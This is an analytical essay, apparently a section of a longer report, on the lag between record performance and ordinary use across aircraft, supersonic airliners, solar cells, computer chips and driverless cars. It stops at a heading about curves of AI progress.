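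| Advance | Significant event | First military use | First civil use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retractable landing gear | 1921 | 1931 | 1930 |
| Turbojet engine | 1941 | 1942 | 1954 |
| Swept wing | 1945 | 1947 | 1954 |
| Delta wing | 1945 | 1948 | None by 1972 |
| Supersonic flight | 1947 | 1953 | None by 1972 |
| High-bypass turbofan engine | 1967 | 1968 | 1970 |

The turbojet and the swept wing are the method's best cases. A forecaster who saw the first American jet fighters in the mid-1940s and expected jet airliners about 15 years later would have been right. The study dates the civil use of both from the first flight of the 707's prototype, but airlines put the 707 into service in 1958, which makes the lags 17 years for the jet engine and 13 for the swept wing. (The study's text gives the jet engine a lag of three years, which must be a slip for 13, since the average in its table works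 out only with 13.) The jet engine's lag also depends on the country, since the British Comet, a jet airliner, carried passengers in 1952.

The military did not always lead, as the landing gear shows. First use of the advances of 1925 to 1940 was divided equally between military and civil aircraft, so the 1930s would have provided little basis for fitting a military-to-civil lag.

Paulisick put the average lag at about three years for military use and just over five for civil use. The civil average includes only advances that civil aviation had adopted. Of the 51 advances, 13 had no civil date. Nine of these came from the last period, 1961 to 1972, and many were too new to have reached civil use. The ten advances of the 1940s that did reach civil use took 8.1 years on average, but by 1972 the delta wing and supersonic flight had gone 27 and 25 years without civil use. Including these two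 raises the average for the twelve to 11.1 years, which is a minimum because neither had yet been adopted. A forecaster therefore cannot use the civil average to estimate the chance that the next advance will be adopted at all.

Hetman thought that, strictly speaking, a forecaster should assume parallel paths only where one development causes the other or both have a common cause. For the first jet airliners, the causal link was clear. Boeing drew on its experience with the B-47 and B-52 jet bombers to develop the 707, which used a commercial version of a military engine. The military programmes had also paid for tooling, test facilities and production methods.

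By 1972 that link had weakened. Paulisick reported that the development of large military aircraft had declined since the mid-1950s, and with it the transfer of hardware to airliners. The armed services had no firm need for a new long-range transport, supersonic or otherwise. He read Lenz's chart as pointing to another jump in transport speed, although his own chapters on development described how the mechanism that produced the last jump had been lost.

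### Three supersonic airliners

By the mid-1950s, when the B-58 bomber appeared, there was evidence that a large aircraft could fly supersonically for long periods. Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, looked back at three decades in which aluminium had replaced wood, fabric and wire, and expected that supersonic transports "will likely handle the bulk of future long-haul traffic". This forecast is about adoption (level 5) and goes well beyond anything in the combat line. Romberg listed economics and sonic boom, the shock wave heard on the ground, among the problems to solve.

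Many people found the expectation natural. *The Supersonic Transport*, a study chapter on whether the public would accept such aircraft, correctly observed that each successive generation of passenger aircraft had been both faster and larger. That pattern then split between the next two airliners, the larger Boeing 747 and the faster Concorde.

Three projects tried to build a supersonic airliner. The costs and development periods in the table come from Harris, and the numbers built and service dates come from the historical record.

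| | Concorde | Tupolev Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain and France | Soviet Union | United States |
| Design speed | Mach 2.2 | Similar to Concorde | Mach 2.7 |
| Development | 1962–75 | Similar timing | 1963–72 |
| Development cost | £1,096 million | Not known | $983 million, including $155 million to close it down |
| Built | 20, of which 14 flew for airlines | 16 | None |
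| Passenger service | January 1976 to October 2003 | November 1977 to June 1978 | None |

Designers could not approach these speeds gradually. As Harris explained, an aircraft's aerodynamic efficiency drops sharply between Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.3, but its engines become more efficient with speed, and around Mach 2 the combined efficiency is again close to its Mach 0.8 value. An airliner's size can grow by a few rows of seats at a time, but the next useful speed after 545 mph was well over 1,000 mph. Aluminium, the usual airframe material, also weakens sharply above Mach 1.7 and is seriously weak by Mach 3.

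Concorde's designers chose Mach 2.2 so they could keep using aluminium alloys. This choice and aerodynamic limits held the aircraft to 120 to 130 seats, and the weight of fuel restricted its range to about the width of the Atlantic. The Americans aimed for Mach 2.7 and about twice the capacity, which meant building the airframe of titanium. Boeing's first design had wings that swung back in flight and weighed a little over 600,000 pounds. By the start of 1968 the estimate had reached 750,000 pounds. The government told Boeing to cut it to 675,000, but Boeing could not do so with the swing-wing and designed a different aircraft. Harris thought the resulting delay may have given opponents in Congress just enough time to end the project.

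Several American airlines once held options to buy Concorde, but when it was ready, only Air France and British Airways, which were committed by contract, took any. The development cost came to about £78 million for each of the 14 aircraft that entered airline service, excluding construction.

Concorde had very little effect on the average speed of air travel. Harris's figures imply that a 707 flew about 3,200 hours a year. If all 14 Concordes had flown that much at 1,450 mph with 125 passengers each, they would have produced about 8 billion passenger-miles a year. According to Paulisick, U.S. airlines alone flew 130 billion in 1970. Moving 6% of those miles from 545 to 1,450 mph would raise the overall average speed to about 566 mph, a gain of 4%. This is an upper limit, because real Concordes flew far fewer hours and often had empty seats.

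### Prestige and the ban on sonic booms

Governments had reasons besides passenger travel to fund supersonic airliners. *The Supersonic Transport as an Instrument of National Power* (Hackney, 1966), an Air Force officer's thesis for the U.S. Army War College, treated the airliner as a matter of national strategy. Horwitch argued that large government projects such as the Apollo Moon programme had succeeded under a kind of protective shield, which included a president's personal commitment. That shield disappeared once the aim was a commercial product. The American supersonic transport was perhaps the first government demonstration programme that arguments about prestige and international rivalry could not save.

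A military precursor is therefore a riskier guide when the follower, unlike a fighter, has to earn its living from passengers.

Regulation is the other main explanation. In *Make America Boom Again*, a policy paper advocating supersonic flight, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argued that the technology existed and that the obstacle was the Federal Aviation Administration's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. They proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard and pointed out that a flight from New York to Los Angeles at twice the speed of sound would take about two hours.

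The ban mattered because it removed the busiest long routes inside the United States, leaving fewer routes over which to spread development costs. Airlines could see it coming for several years before 1973. But it did not stop supersonic flights over the Atlantic, and even there only the two national airlines with contracts bought the aircraft. Pan American and TWA, the largest American airlines on the option list, dropped out in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. The market would have been larger without the ban, but whether it would have been large enough depends on what the flights cost and what passengers would pay.

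### What an hour is worth

A traveller who considers only money and time will choose the faster aircraft if

*c*(S) − *c*(A) < *w* × (*h*(A) − *h*(S))

where *c* is the cost of the trip, *h* is the time it takes, S and A stand for supersonic and ordinary aircraft, and *w* is what the traveller would pay to save an hour. The extra cost has to be less than the hours saved times the value of an hour.

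*The Value of Time*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study of the demand for air travel, applied this rule to a hypothetical supersonic aircraft that would cruise at 1,500 mph and enter service in 1975. If a new aircraft is both faster and cheaper, everyone gains by switching. If it is faster but more expensive, only travellers whose price of time exceeds the extra cost divided by the hours saved gain by switching, and the new aircraft's share is the percentage of travellers above that threshold. The study left out prestige and the fear of flying something new.

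The first jets fell into the first case. They were faster than the piston airliners and also carried more people for more hours a year. Harris multiplied seats, speed and annual hours to get each type's output. A Douglas DC-6B produced 52 million seat-miles a year and a Boeing 707 produced 250 million, 4.8 times as many. Seats account for a factor of 2.2, speed for 1.7 and hours for 1.3. Productivity at Canada's two main airlines grew by 5.3% a year from 1960 to 1971, and passengers received much of the gain as lower fares, so even travellers who placed no value on the time saved had a reason to prefer the jet.

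Concorde fell into the second case. Take a crossing from London to New York, about 3,450 miles, which took roughly 3.5 hours by Concorde and 7 by ordinary jet. The break-even price of time is then the extra fare divided by 3.5. The table assumes, for illustration, that the ordinary crossing costs $200, that the median traveller would pay $10 to save an hour, and that one traveller in six would pay more than $20. (The last assumption is a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the logarithm.)

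| Supersonic cost ÷ ordinary cost | Extra cost | Break-even price of an hour | Share who choose supersonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $20 | $6 | 79% |
| 1.2 | $40 | $11 | 42% |
| 1.5 | $100 | $29 | 7% |
| 2 | $200 | $57 | 0.6% |
| 3 | $400 | $114 | Under 0.1% |

Other assumptions would change the shares, but adoption would still be very sensitive to the premium between about 10% and 50% and almost nonexistent above that. Concorde did better than a calculation like this suggests, because some of its passengers compared it with first class and some presumably wanted to have flown on it.

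Concorde's premium was bound to be large. At 1,450 mph with 125 seats, it produced about 181,000 seat-miles per flight hour, while a 747 with 500 seats at 545 mph produced about 272,000. To match the 747's cost per seat-mile, Concorde would have had to cost a third less per flight hour, counting fuel, crew, maintenance and the price of the aircraft. Even against a 747 with 400 seats, it would have had to cost a sixth less. Harris also noted that supersonic aircraft burn a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive while Concorde was being finished. Noise restrictions limited its hours, and its speed gave it the scheduling problems of a short-range aircraft, which spends much of the day on the ground between flights. Harris concluded that speed was the only quality Concorde had of those that had made the first jets attractive to airlines.

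Premiums and shares also affect each other. If few travellers pay the premium, manufacturers sell few aircraft, and the price of each must cover more of the development cost. The premium then rises and the share falls further.

### Hours saved shrink as speed grows

A speed curve on a logarithmic scale makes every doubling look equally important. But the time for a trip is distance divided by speed, so each doubling saves travellers half as much time as the one before. The next table gives the time to cover 3,450 miles at the cruising speed of each generation. The first two aircraft could not cross the Atlantic without many stops, so their times show only the effect of speed over that distance.

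| Aircraft | Cruising speed (mph) | Hours for 3,450 miles | Hours saved over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Trimotor | 120 | 28.8 | |
| Douglas DC-3 | 180 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Lockheed L-049 | 310 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Boeing 707 | 545 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Concorde's design speed | 1,450 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Boeing 2707's design speed | 1,780 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The DC-3's extra 60 mph saved more than twice as many hours as Concorde's extra 905 mph. Raising the speed from Mach 2.2 to Mach 2.7, which required Boeing to use titanium, would have saved less than half an hour.

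The same point follows from the formula for the time cost of a trip, *wD*/*v*, where *w* is the value of an hour, *D* is distance and *v* is speed. A 1% increase in speed saves about 1% of this cost. The value of an hour rises roughly with income. If income grows by 2% a year and airliner speed by 4.7%, as it did from the Trimotor of 1926 to the 707 of 1959, each further 1% of speed is worth about 2.6% less every year. The exponential growth in speed that makes a straight line on the chart therefore becomes less valuable to the customer over time, unless incomes grow at least as fast.

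Time on the ground further weakens the case for speed. If a transatlantic traveller spends four hours getting to and from airports and waiting in them, the journey takes 11 hours by ordinary jet and 7.5 by Concorde. Concorde halves the flight time but shortens the whole journey by only about a third.

An air force may pay a great deal for the last 10% of speed, because a faster interceptor may catch a bomber that a slower one would miss. Airlines don't get this return from speed, which is the main weakness in using combat aircraft as a precursor for airliners. Combat aircraft and airliner speeds rose roughly in parallel for as long as extra speed was cheap enough for both air forces and airlines.

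Hetman's report also describes a method for forecasting adoption, called substitution analysis, which assumes that a new technology's share of use rises along an S-curve as it replaces the old one. Hetman would apply it only when the substitution has already begun, the curve has started to turn upwards, continued substitution looks technically feasible, and the forecaster can calculate the eventual potential. In 1962 supersonic airliners had no share of use from which to draw such a curve, so a forecaster who followed these rules would have declined to predict how many people would fly in them.

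### Best practice and average practice

Even when customers want the newest equipment, the fleet changes slowly. The economist W. E. G. Salter analysed this delay in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). He distinguished best practice (the most efficient technique a firm would install at current prices) from average practice (the performance of all equipment in use). Old equipment stays in use as long as its revenue covers its running costs, because the owner has already paid for it. A new machine replaces it only when the new machine's full cost, including its purchase price, is lower than the old one's running costs.

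Suppose airlines retire a fraction *d* of the fleet each year and replace it with the best aircraft on sale, whose performance grows at rate *g*. Aircraft of age *a* make up a share *d*e^(−*da*) of the fleet, and their performance is e^(−*ga*) times that of today's best. Summed over all ages, the fleet's average performance is *d*/(*d* + *g*) of the best. With *d* at 4% and *g* at 3%, the average is 0.04/0.07, or 0.57, of the best.

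The ratio stays constant, so this model gives a reason to expect a constant lag. Setting 0.57 equal to e^(−*gL*) gives *L* = ln(1 + *g*/*d*)/*g*, or 18.7 years. The lag is the time purchases take to spread through the fleet.

A growing fleet is younger because some purchases are additions rather than replacements. If the fleet grows at rate *n*, the ratio becomes (*d* + *n*)/(*d* + *n* + *g*). Paulisick reports that American airlines flew almost 40 billion passenger-miles in 1960 and 130 billion in 1970, growth of about 12% a year. If capacity grew as fast, the ratio would be 0.16/0.19, or 0.84, and the lag would be under six years. If growth then slowed to 4%, the lag would eventually rise to about 11 years, with no change in technology or buyers' habits. A forecaster who measured the lag during the boom would therefore underestimate it for the years that followed.

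Canadian airlines in the 1960s and 1970s behaved much as the model would suggest. According to Harris, jets accounted for 78.3% of the regional airlines' ton-hours in 1975. The two main airlines had reached the same share of flying hours in 1970, so the regional airlines were five years behind. They could follow so closely because suitable, profitable jets were on sale.

The calculation assumes that airlines keep buying the best aircraft available. Suppose instead that the frontier keeps improving at 3% a year, but from now on airlines buy only aircraft as good as today's best because anything better costs too much. After *t* years, the fleet average is 1 − 0.43e^(−0.04*t*), with today's best set to 1.

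| Years after buyers stop following the frontier | Frontier | Fleet average | Fleet average ÷ frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 3.32 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

The fleet average keeps rising for decades, because airlines are still retiring aircraft much worse than the ones they buy. In the first ten years it rises by about 25%, compared with 35% if airlines had continued to follow the frontier. An analyst who watched only the average might not notice the change for years, although it would be visible at once in what airlines ordered.

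In the 1960s airlines ordered the 747, whose engines gave about three times the thrust of the first 707's, and used the extra power to carry up to 500 people instead of to fly faster. The military had led here too. The Air Force needed a very large cargo aircraft, the C-5, and paid at least $30 million towards a Pratt & Whitney engine that lost the competition but became the direct basis of the 747's. General Electric's winning engine flew on the C-5 in 1968, and a commercial version powered the DC-10. The high-bypass turbofan reached airlines two years after the military first used it, a much shorter lag than the jet engine's. Lenz's comparison with the fastest combat aircraft would have missed the C-5, a slow transport that was the useful precursor for long-haul airliners in 1970.

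In 1979, Harris did not expect another dramatic gain from using more engine power to make aircraft faster and larger. Researchers were now working on fuel and maintenance costs, noise and safety. New high-bypass engines used about 20% less fuel than the first turbofans, and smoother airflow over the wing might eventually improve cruising efficiency by 25% or more. A forecaster in 1979 would have learned more from a chart of fuel burned per seat-mile than from a chart of speed.

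## Where records did and did not predict use: solar cells, computer chips and driverless cars

The speed of combat aircraft stopped being a guide to the speed of airliners when airlines stopped paying for speed. Buyers of solar cells, by contrast, do pay for efficiency, which is what the record charts plot. The best-known curve for computer chips, Moore's law, included production costs from the start. Driverless cars had an impressive demonstration in 1995, but the general public could not hire a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

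### Solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of incoming sunlight that it turns into electricity. Manufacturers join many cells behind glass to make a module, or solar panel. The U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), publishes charts of record efficiencies for both. The *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* starts in 1976 and covers about 28 types of cell. The *Champion Photovoltaic Module Efficiency Chart* starts in 1988. For either chart, an independent laboratory must confirm the result at 25°C under a standard spectrum of light.

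Both charts plot records. A module is closer to a product than a cell is, but a record module may not be for sale, and the smallest class on the module chart includes modules the size of a sheet of paper.

Figures for the efficiency of ordinary modules have to come from market data. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) gives the average efficiency of modules sold as 6.3% in 1975, 8.0% in 1979 and 13.5% in 2001. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives 15.2% as typical for 2012. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives a shipment-weighted average for silicon modules of 21.6% in late 2023 and 22.0% a year later.

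The next table compares these averages with the best laboratory cells made of silicon, the material in about 98% of the modules produced in 2024. The cell dates come from the historical record. The date when the average module reached 20% is interpolated between 2012 and 2023.

| Efficiency | Best silicon cell | Average module sold | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1954 | 1975 | 21 |
| 8% | 1957 | 1979 | 22 |
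| 13.5% | 1960 | 2001 | 41 |
| 20% | 1985 | About 2021 | 36 |
| 22% | About 1988 | 2024 | 36 |

Part of the lag arises because modules are less efficient than their cells, losing some light to the glass, the frame and the gaps between cells. Comparing record modules with average modules shortens the lag, but it is still at least 28 years. NLR's *Champion Module Efficiencies* (2026) includes a small 22.7% module from the University of New South Wales, made in the mid-1990s, and the average module was still slightly less efficient than that in 2024.

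The lag nearly doubled between 1979 and 2001, then shortened a little. The cells of 1960 had been developed for different buyers from those who bought the modules of 2001. The early records came when satellite builders were the main customers, and they wanted as many watts per square metre as possible because a rocket has little room for panels. According to Nemet, satellites still took 96% of the market in 1974, but by 1979 uses on the ground had 64%. Buyers on the ground wanted a low cost per watt, so manufacturers used the whole silicon wafer, including its poorer edges, and a cheaper finish on the glass. Some of the first modules for use on the ground were made from cells that the space programme had rejected.

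A forecaster who measured the 41-year lag in 2001 and applied it to 2024 would have predicted an average module efficiency of 18 or 19%, the record in 1983. The actual average was 22.0%. Missing by three or four points over 23 years is respectable, but the forecast understated the improvement since 2001 by about half. Records had risen unusually fast between 1983 and 1990, after governments spent $1.5 billion on solar research in five years, and the average module caught up with those gains sooner than the old lag implied.

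Since then, record efficiency has risen more slowly. The best silicon cell of 1999 was about 25% efficient, and pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports a record of 28.1%, close to silicon's theoretical limit of about 29%. The average module has been catching up, from little more than half the efficiency of the record cell in 2001 to four fifths of it in 2024.

It is uncertain how close it has come. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the efficiency of commercial silicon modules at just under 25%, but that figure probably describes the best modules on sale. The previous year's edition listed products from 18.8% to 23.8%, and PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, on the industry's technology roadmap, gives 23.5% for the type that now leads the market.

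#### Why buyers followed the record

If a solar module becomes twice as efficient at turning light into electricity but costs the same to make, each watt costs half as much. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that module costs fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars, and attributed almost a quarter of the fall to efficiency, more than to any other single technical change.

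Higher efficiency also lets householders get more power from a small roof. *Tracking the Sun* (Barbose, Darghouth and colleagues, 2024) found that American home systems had grown more powerful in step with module efficiency, while the share of the roof they covered hardly changed. More efficient panels also spread the cost of installation over more watts.

Laboratories also directly influenced commercial solar cells. Nemet counted 16 record advances in cell efficiency after 1980. Universities and government laboratories made ten of them, although they manufactured almost no cells. This influence is the causal link that Hetman wanted before anyone used one technology to forecast another.

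For at least two decades, however, a growing share of buyers chose solar modules that were further from the record efficiency. Modules made of polycrystalline silicon, which is cast as a block of many crystals, are less efficient than those cut from a single crystal, but Nemet assumed that they cost about 10% less. Their share of the market rose from nothing in 1979 to half in 2001. By 2024 it was back to zero, according to Fraunhofer ISE.

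#### Records that stayed off the roof

A reader who follows the highest line on the cell chart, instead of the line for silicon, gets a completely different forecast.

| Result | Efficiency | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best cell of any type | 47.6% | Lenses or mirrors concentrate the sunlight |
| Four-junction module, University of New South Wales | 40.6% | Concentrated sunlight |
| Triple-junction module, Fraunhofer ISE | 34.4% | 0.08 square metres, no concentration |
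| Perovskite-on-silicon module, Longi | 29.4% | 1.7 square metres, no concentration |
| Perovskite cell, Hainan University | 28.0% | 0.05 square centimetres |
| Average silicon module shipped in 2024 | 22.0% | Full-size product |

The first three types stack layers of different semiconductors that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. They are expensive, and their main market is in space. Fraunhofer ISE's *World's Most Efficient Solar Module* (2026) explains that the 34.4% module uses cells that their manufacturer first developed for satellites. Concentrating systems also have to track the sun, and they work badly under cloud. None of these types has a significant share of the market despite the large gap in efficiency, since buyers with cheap land will choose panels that cost less per watt.

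Perovskites, a newer family of crystalline materials, show how much a record can depend on size. The 28.0% cell almost matches the best silicon, but its area is less than a tenth of a square centimetre, the smallest that the record tables accept. The same update lists 22.1% for a perovskite module of 0.08 square metres and 19.3% for one of 0.72 square metres. Large areas are harder to coat evenly, so the record for a full-size module is a better guide to deployed performance. By that standard, perovskite on top of silicon is a much stronger candidate than perovskite alone, since Longi's module is already full-size and more efficient than any silicon module. Efficiency tests do not show whether such modules can last 25 years on a roof.

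#### Efficiency did not forecast adoption

A forecaster who knew the lag could predict roughly how good a solar panel would be, but not how many people would buy one. Sales depended on the price, and price forecasts were much too high. In 2005 Nemet extended the historical relation between price and cumulative production, assuming that the industry would grow by 11% a year, and projected that modules would cost $1.00 per watt in 2027 and $0.10 in 2086, in 2002 dollars. His engineering model, which accounted for limits on efficiency and factory size, gave $0.63 in 2050 even with 30 terawatts installed.

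The price fell below $1.00 by about 2012. Fraunhofer ISE reports an average of $0.13 per watt in 2024, or about $0.07 in 2002 dollars, with just over two terawatts installed. Oversupply had pushed prices down, so that figure exaggerates the fall in costs, but no plausible correction would make either forecast accurate. Installed capacity had grown by about 27% a year over the previous decade. Nemet was right to doubt the method, since he showed that two surveys of past prices implied dates 28 years apart for the same price target. But solar panels became cheap decades earlier than either calculation projected.

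Solar panels in use are young, like the aircraft in a fast-growing fleet. More than a quarter of the world's solar capacity at the end of 2024 was less than a year old. At that rate of growth, the average panel in use is only about four years behind the average panel sold, and most of the lag between record cells and panels in use comes before the sale.

### Computer chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. This prediction became known as Moore's law. Moore plotted the number of components at which each component was cheapest, though many people remember the law as being about how many components engineers could fit on a chip.

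For chips of a given year, that number is neither very small nor very large. A chip with few components wastes its package, which costs about the same whatever is inside. A chip with many is likely to contain a defect that ruins it. A simplified model shows the trade-off. Suppose that making and packaging a chip costs *K*, and that a chip with *n* components works with probability e^(−*n*/*m*), where *m* reflects the quality of the factory. The cost per working component is then

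*c* = *K* × e^(*n*/*m*) / *n*

which is lowest when *n* = *m*. If *m* is 50, a chip with 10 components costs 2.2 times as much per component as one with 50, and a chip with 200 costs five times as much. If engineers improve the factory until *m* is 100, the cheapest chip has twice as many components, and each costs half as much.

Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components, and he forecast that this number would reach 65,000 in 1975. Engineers could have made a more complex chip in 1965 as a demonstration, and a curve of such records would have been higher. But Moore plotted the chips with the lowest cost per component, which customers would prefer, and he forecast a fall in cost as well as a rise in complexity. The lag before use was short because a factory that had reached a point on the curve had little left to do.

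The rate Moore first forecast was right for about a decade. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) used data published in 1977 by Robert Noyce, who co-founded the chip maker Intel with Moore. In these data, the number of components per circuit grew by a factor of two billion per 30 years, or doubled every 0.97 years. Moore had slowed his forecast in 1975 to a doubling about every two years.

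Transistor speed is a better parallel to the speed record. By the mid-1960s the fastest transistors worked at over a gigahertz (a billion cycles a second), while the fastest computer, the CDC 6600, ran at 10 megahertz, about a hundred times slower. Much of that gap was unavoidable, because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors in each clock cycle. In 2006 IBM and the Georgia Institute of Technology ran a silicon-germanium transistor at 500 gigahertz by cooling it to within five degrees of absolute zero, and at about 350 gigahertz at room temperature. The fastest personal computers then ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so the ratio was still about a hundred.

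Clock speeds stalled at about that time and have not doubled in the twenty years since, although a forecaster who trusted that ratio would have expected computers to keep getting faster with the transistor record. Faster clocks produced more heat than a cheap fan could remove. Manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, and the component count kept growing. Of the two curves, only the component count, which had cost built into it, continued to predict the chips on sale.

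### Driverless cars

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%). They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves. In Bright's terms, this was a field trial (level 3) of part of the task.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, then organised three races for vehicles with nobody on board:

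- **2004:** None finished a course of about 150 miles in the Mojave Desert. The best covered less than eight.
- **2005:** Five finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.
- **2007:** Six finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets on a closed air base, among other moving vehicles. Carnegie Mellon's car won.

Going from eight miles to 132 in nineteen months looked like the steep part of a curve, and forecasts followed. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. All three forecasts gave dates for use, so readers were not mistaking a claim about what would be possible for one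 about deployment.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. First commercial use came three years later than Brin had predicted. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without launching its planned service. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and early in 2026 it reported more than 400,000. The service is growing fast, but Americans make something like a billion trips a day, so it accounts for about one trip in 20,000.

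#### A good drive and a safe service

The share of the distance that a car steers itself is a poor measure of how close it is to working without a driver. The relevant measure is the number of miles between serious failures, which can't be estimated well from a single trip. If failures occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). A car that crashes once every 10,000 miles would be a terrible driver, but it would have a 75% chance of crossing the United States without a crash. A service that used such cars to give 400,000 five-mile rides a week would cover two million miles and have about 200 crashes a week.

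By the same formula, a tester needs about 3/*r* miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *r*. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a car is at least as safe on that measure takes nearly 300 million miles without a death, or about 100,000 drives across the country. The 1995 drive was too short to rule out an average of one fatal failure every 950 miles.

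Google reported in 2012 that its cars had covered 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. That was the best evidence of its time, but by the same rule it showed only that accidents happened less than once every 100,000 miles, while ordinary drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. The cars also had people ready to take over. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a driver in 2025, enough to compare their rates of common kinds of crash with those of human drivers, but not enough to establish the rate of deaths.

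A rare failure can also affect a whole company. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, the company stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. A solar panel that fails produces no electricity, and chip makers find most faulty chips before they leave the factory, so both industries can include the cost of failures in their prices.

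### What large collections of curves plot

Three cases are a small sample, and two collections cover many more technologies. Lienhard, an American professor of mechanical engineering, assembled fourteen curves, from clocks and steam engines to particle accelerators. He assumed that people expect a certain proportional improvement in a device within one working lifetime of about thirty years, and will neither demand nor absorb more. If the factor is *n*, performance follows

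*Q* = *Q*₀ × *n*^((*t* − *t*₀)/30)

and it grows by a factor of e (2.72) every 30/ln *n* years, which he called the time constant.

| Technology | Measure | Factor in 30 years | Time constant in years | What the points are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1.95 | 45.1 | Estimates for early clocks, then prizewinning and observatory clocks |
| Land transport | Speed | 1.86 | 48.5 | Early steam cars and locomotives, then record cars |
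| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 2.5 | 32.6 | Mostly working engines |
| Air transport | Speed | 10.1 | 13 | Airships, service fighters, racers, research aircraft |
| Human flight | Greatest height | 2.64 | 31.0 | Records |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Greatest height | 807 | 4.5 | Records |

Steam efficiency comes closest to measuring ordinary use, because the earliest figure comes from tests on Newcomen engines already at work around Newcastle. The land-speed series begins with machines such as Stephenson's *Rocket*, at 29 mph, and ends with Craig Breedlove's jet-powered car, at 614 mph in 1965. Lienhard found that land speed increased at the same rate for over a century and a half. That is hard to reconcile with his explanation, because 614-mph cars had not come into ordinary use. The steady rate shows that people kept trying to break the record.

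Lienhard avoided one of Stine's mistakes by starting a new curve when a new technology replaced an old one, so cars and aircraft have separate lines. But his air-speed line mixes stages of development much as Stine's did. It includes fighters in squadron service in the First World War, seaplanes built for the Schneider Trophy races and rocket aircraft dropped from bombers, and ends with the X-15 in 1967. If the record had kept growing with his time constant of 13 years, it would have reached about 11,400 mph by 1979, when his article came out, but it had not changed since 1967.

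He could defend his rule because it applies only while people are motivated to improve the measure, and he thought there was little reason left to raise air speeds because starting, stopping and turning now determined how long a journey took. However, a forecaster needs to know in advance when the motivation will end, and the curve does not show this.

His more ambitious claim was that technologies invented before the 1830s had time constants of around forty years, and that the constant had since fallen exponentially with the date of invention. By this formula, a device invented in 1979 should improve by a factor of e every eight months, and by a factor of five million in a decade. Solar cells are a reasonable test. The formula gives a time constant of about 1.3 years for a technology of 1954, but the average module's efficiency improved with a time constant of about 34 years between 1975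 and 2001, and the cost per watt fell with a time constant of about 10 years between 1980 and 2012. Solar cell efficiency has a physical limit, but so does the efficiency of the steam engines that Lienhard included. For a device invented in 2026, the formula gives a factor of e every nine weeks, or more than 10²⁴ in ten years, which is as implausible as Stine's near-infinite speed for 1982.

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico assembled the Performance Curve Database, which is closer to what buyers experience because it covers products that people bought rather than record performances. Most of its series give a product's unit price or cost each year, often with the quantity produced. Béla Nagy and colleagues used 62 of these series in a 2013 comparison of forecasting formulas, and found that cost tended to fall predictably with time and, slightly more reliably, with cumulative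 production.

Such data still lean towards technologies that succeeded. A product needs years of sales before it has a price series, so supersonic airliners and concentrating solar cells are unlikely to appear. Kavlak and colleagues add that studies of this type rely on correlations to identify what drives costs, without modelling how the product changed. A price series is therefore good evidence of how a successful technology gets cheaper, but it does little to show that a new one will succeed.

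### When a record leads use by a steady lag

The cases suggest that ordinary products follow a record at a fairly regular distance when buyers pay for the plotted measure, the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling, and failures either do little harm or are easy to catch before they do. Silicon solar cells have met all three conditions since the 1980s. The record multi-junction cells don't meet the cost condition, clock speed stopped meeting it when heat made higher speeds too expensive, and driverless cars had trouble meeting the condition on failures.

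The lag can change even when these conditions hold. Silicon modules seem to have met them throughout the 1980s and 1990s, yet the lag in 2001 was almost twice what it had been in 1979. The average module was still improving, but it was following a burst of progress that satellite buyers had paid for. As with combat aircraft and airliners, the people who paid for the record and the people who bought the product wanted different things.

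Tolerance of failure is not strictly necessary either. Jet airliners followed jet bombers even though passengers do not accept airliners that crash. Two aircraft of the first type, the British Comet, crashed in early 1954 when their cabins burst, and airlines did not fly the Comet again until a redesigned version appeared in 1958. The Boeing 707, which drew on the company's jet bombers, entered service in the same month as the redesigned Comet. Military crews had found many of the faults of large jets before any passenger flew on one, in an air force that accepted losses no airline could. Driverless cars had no such precursor, so their developers had to look for rare failures on public roads, at first with a person behind the wheel, among people who had not agreed to take part.

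## How the curves of AI progress are built

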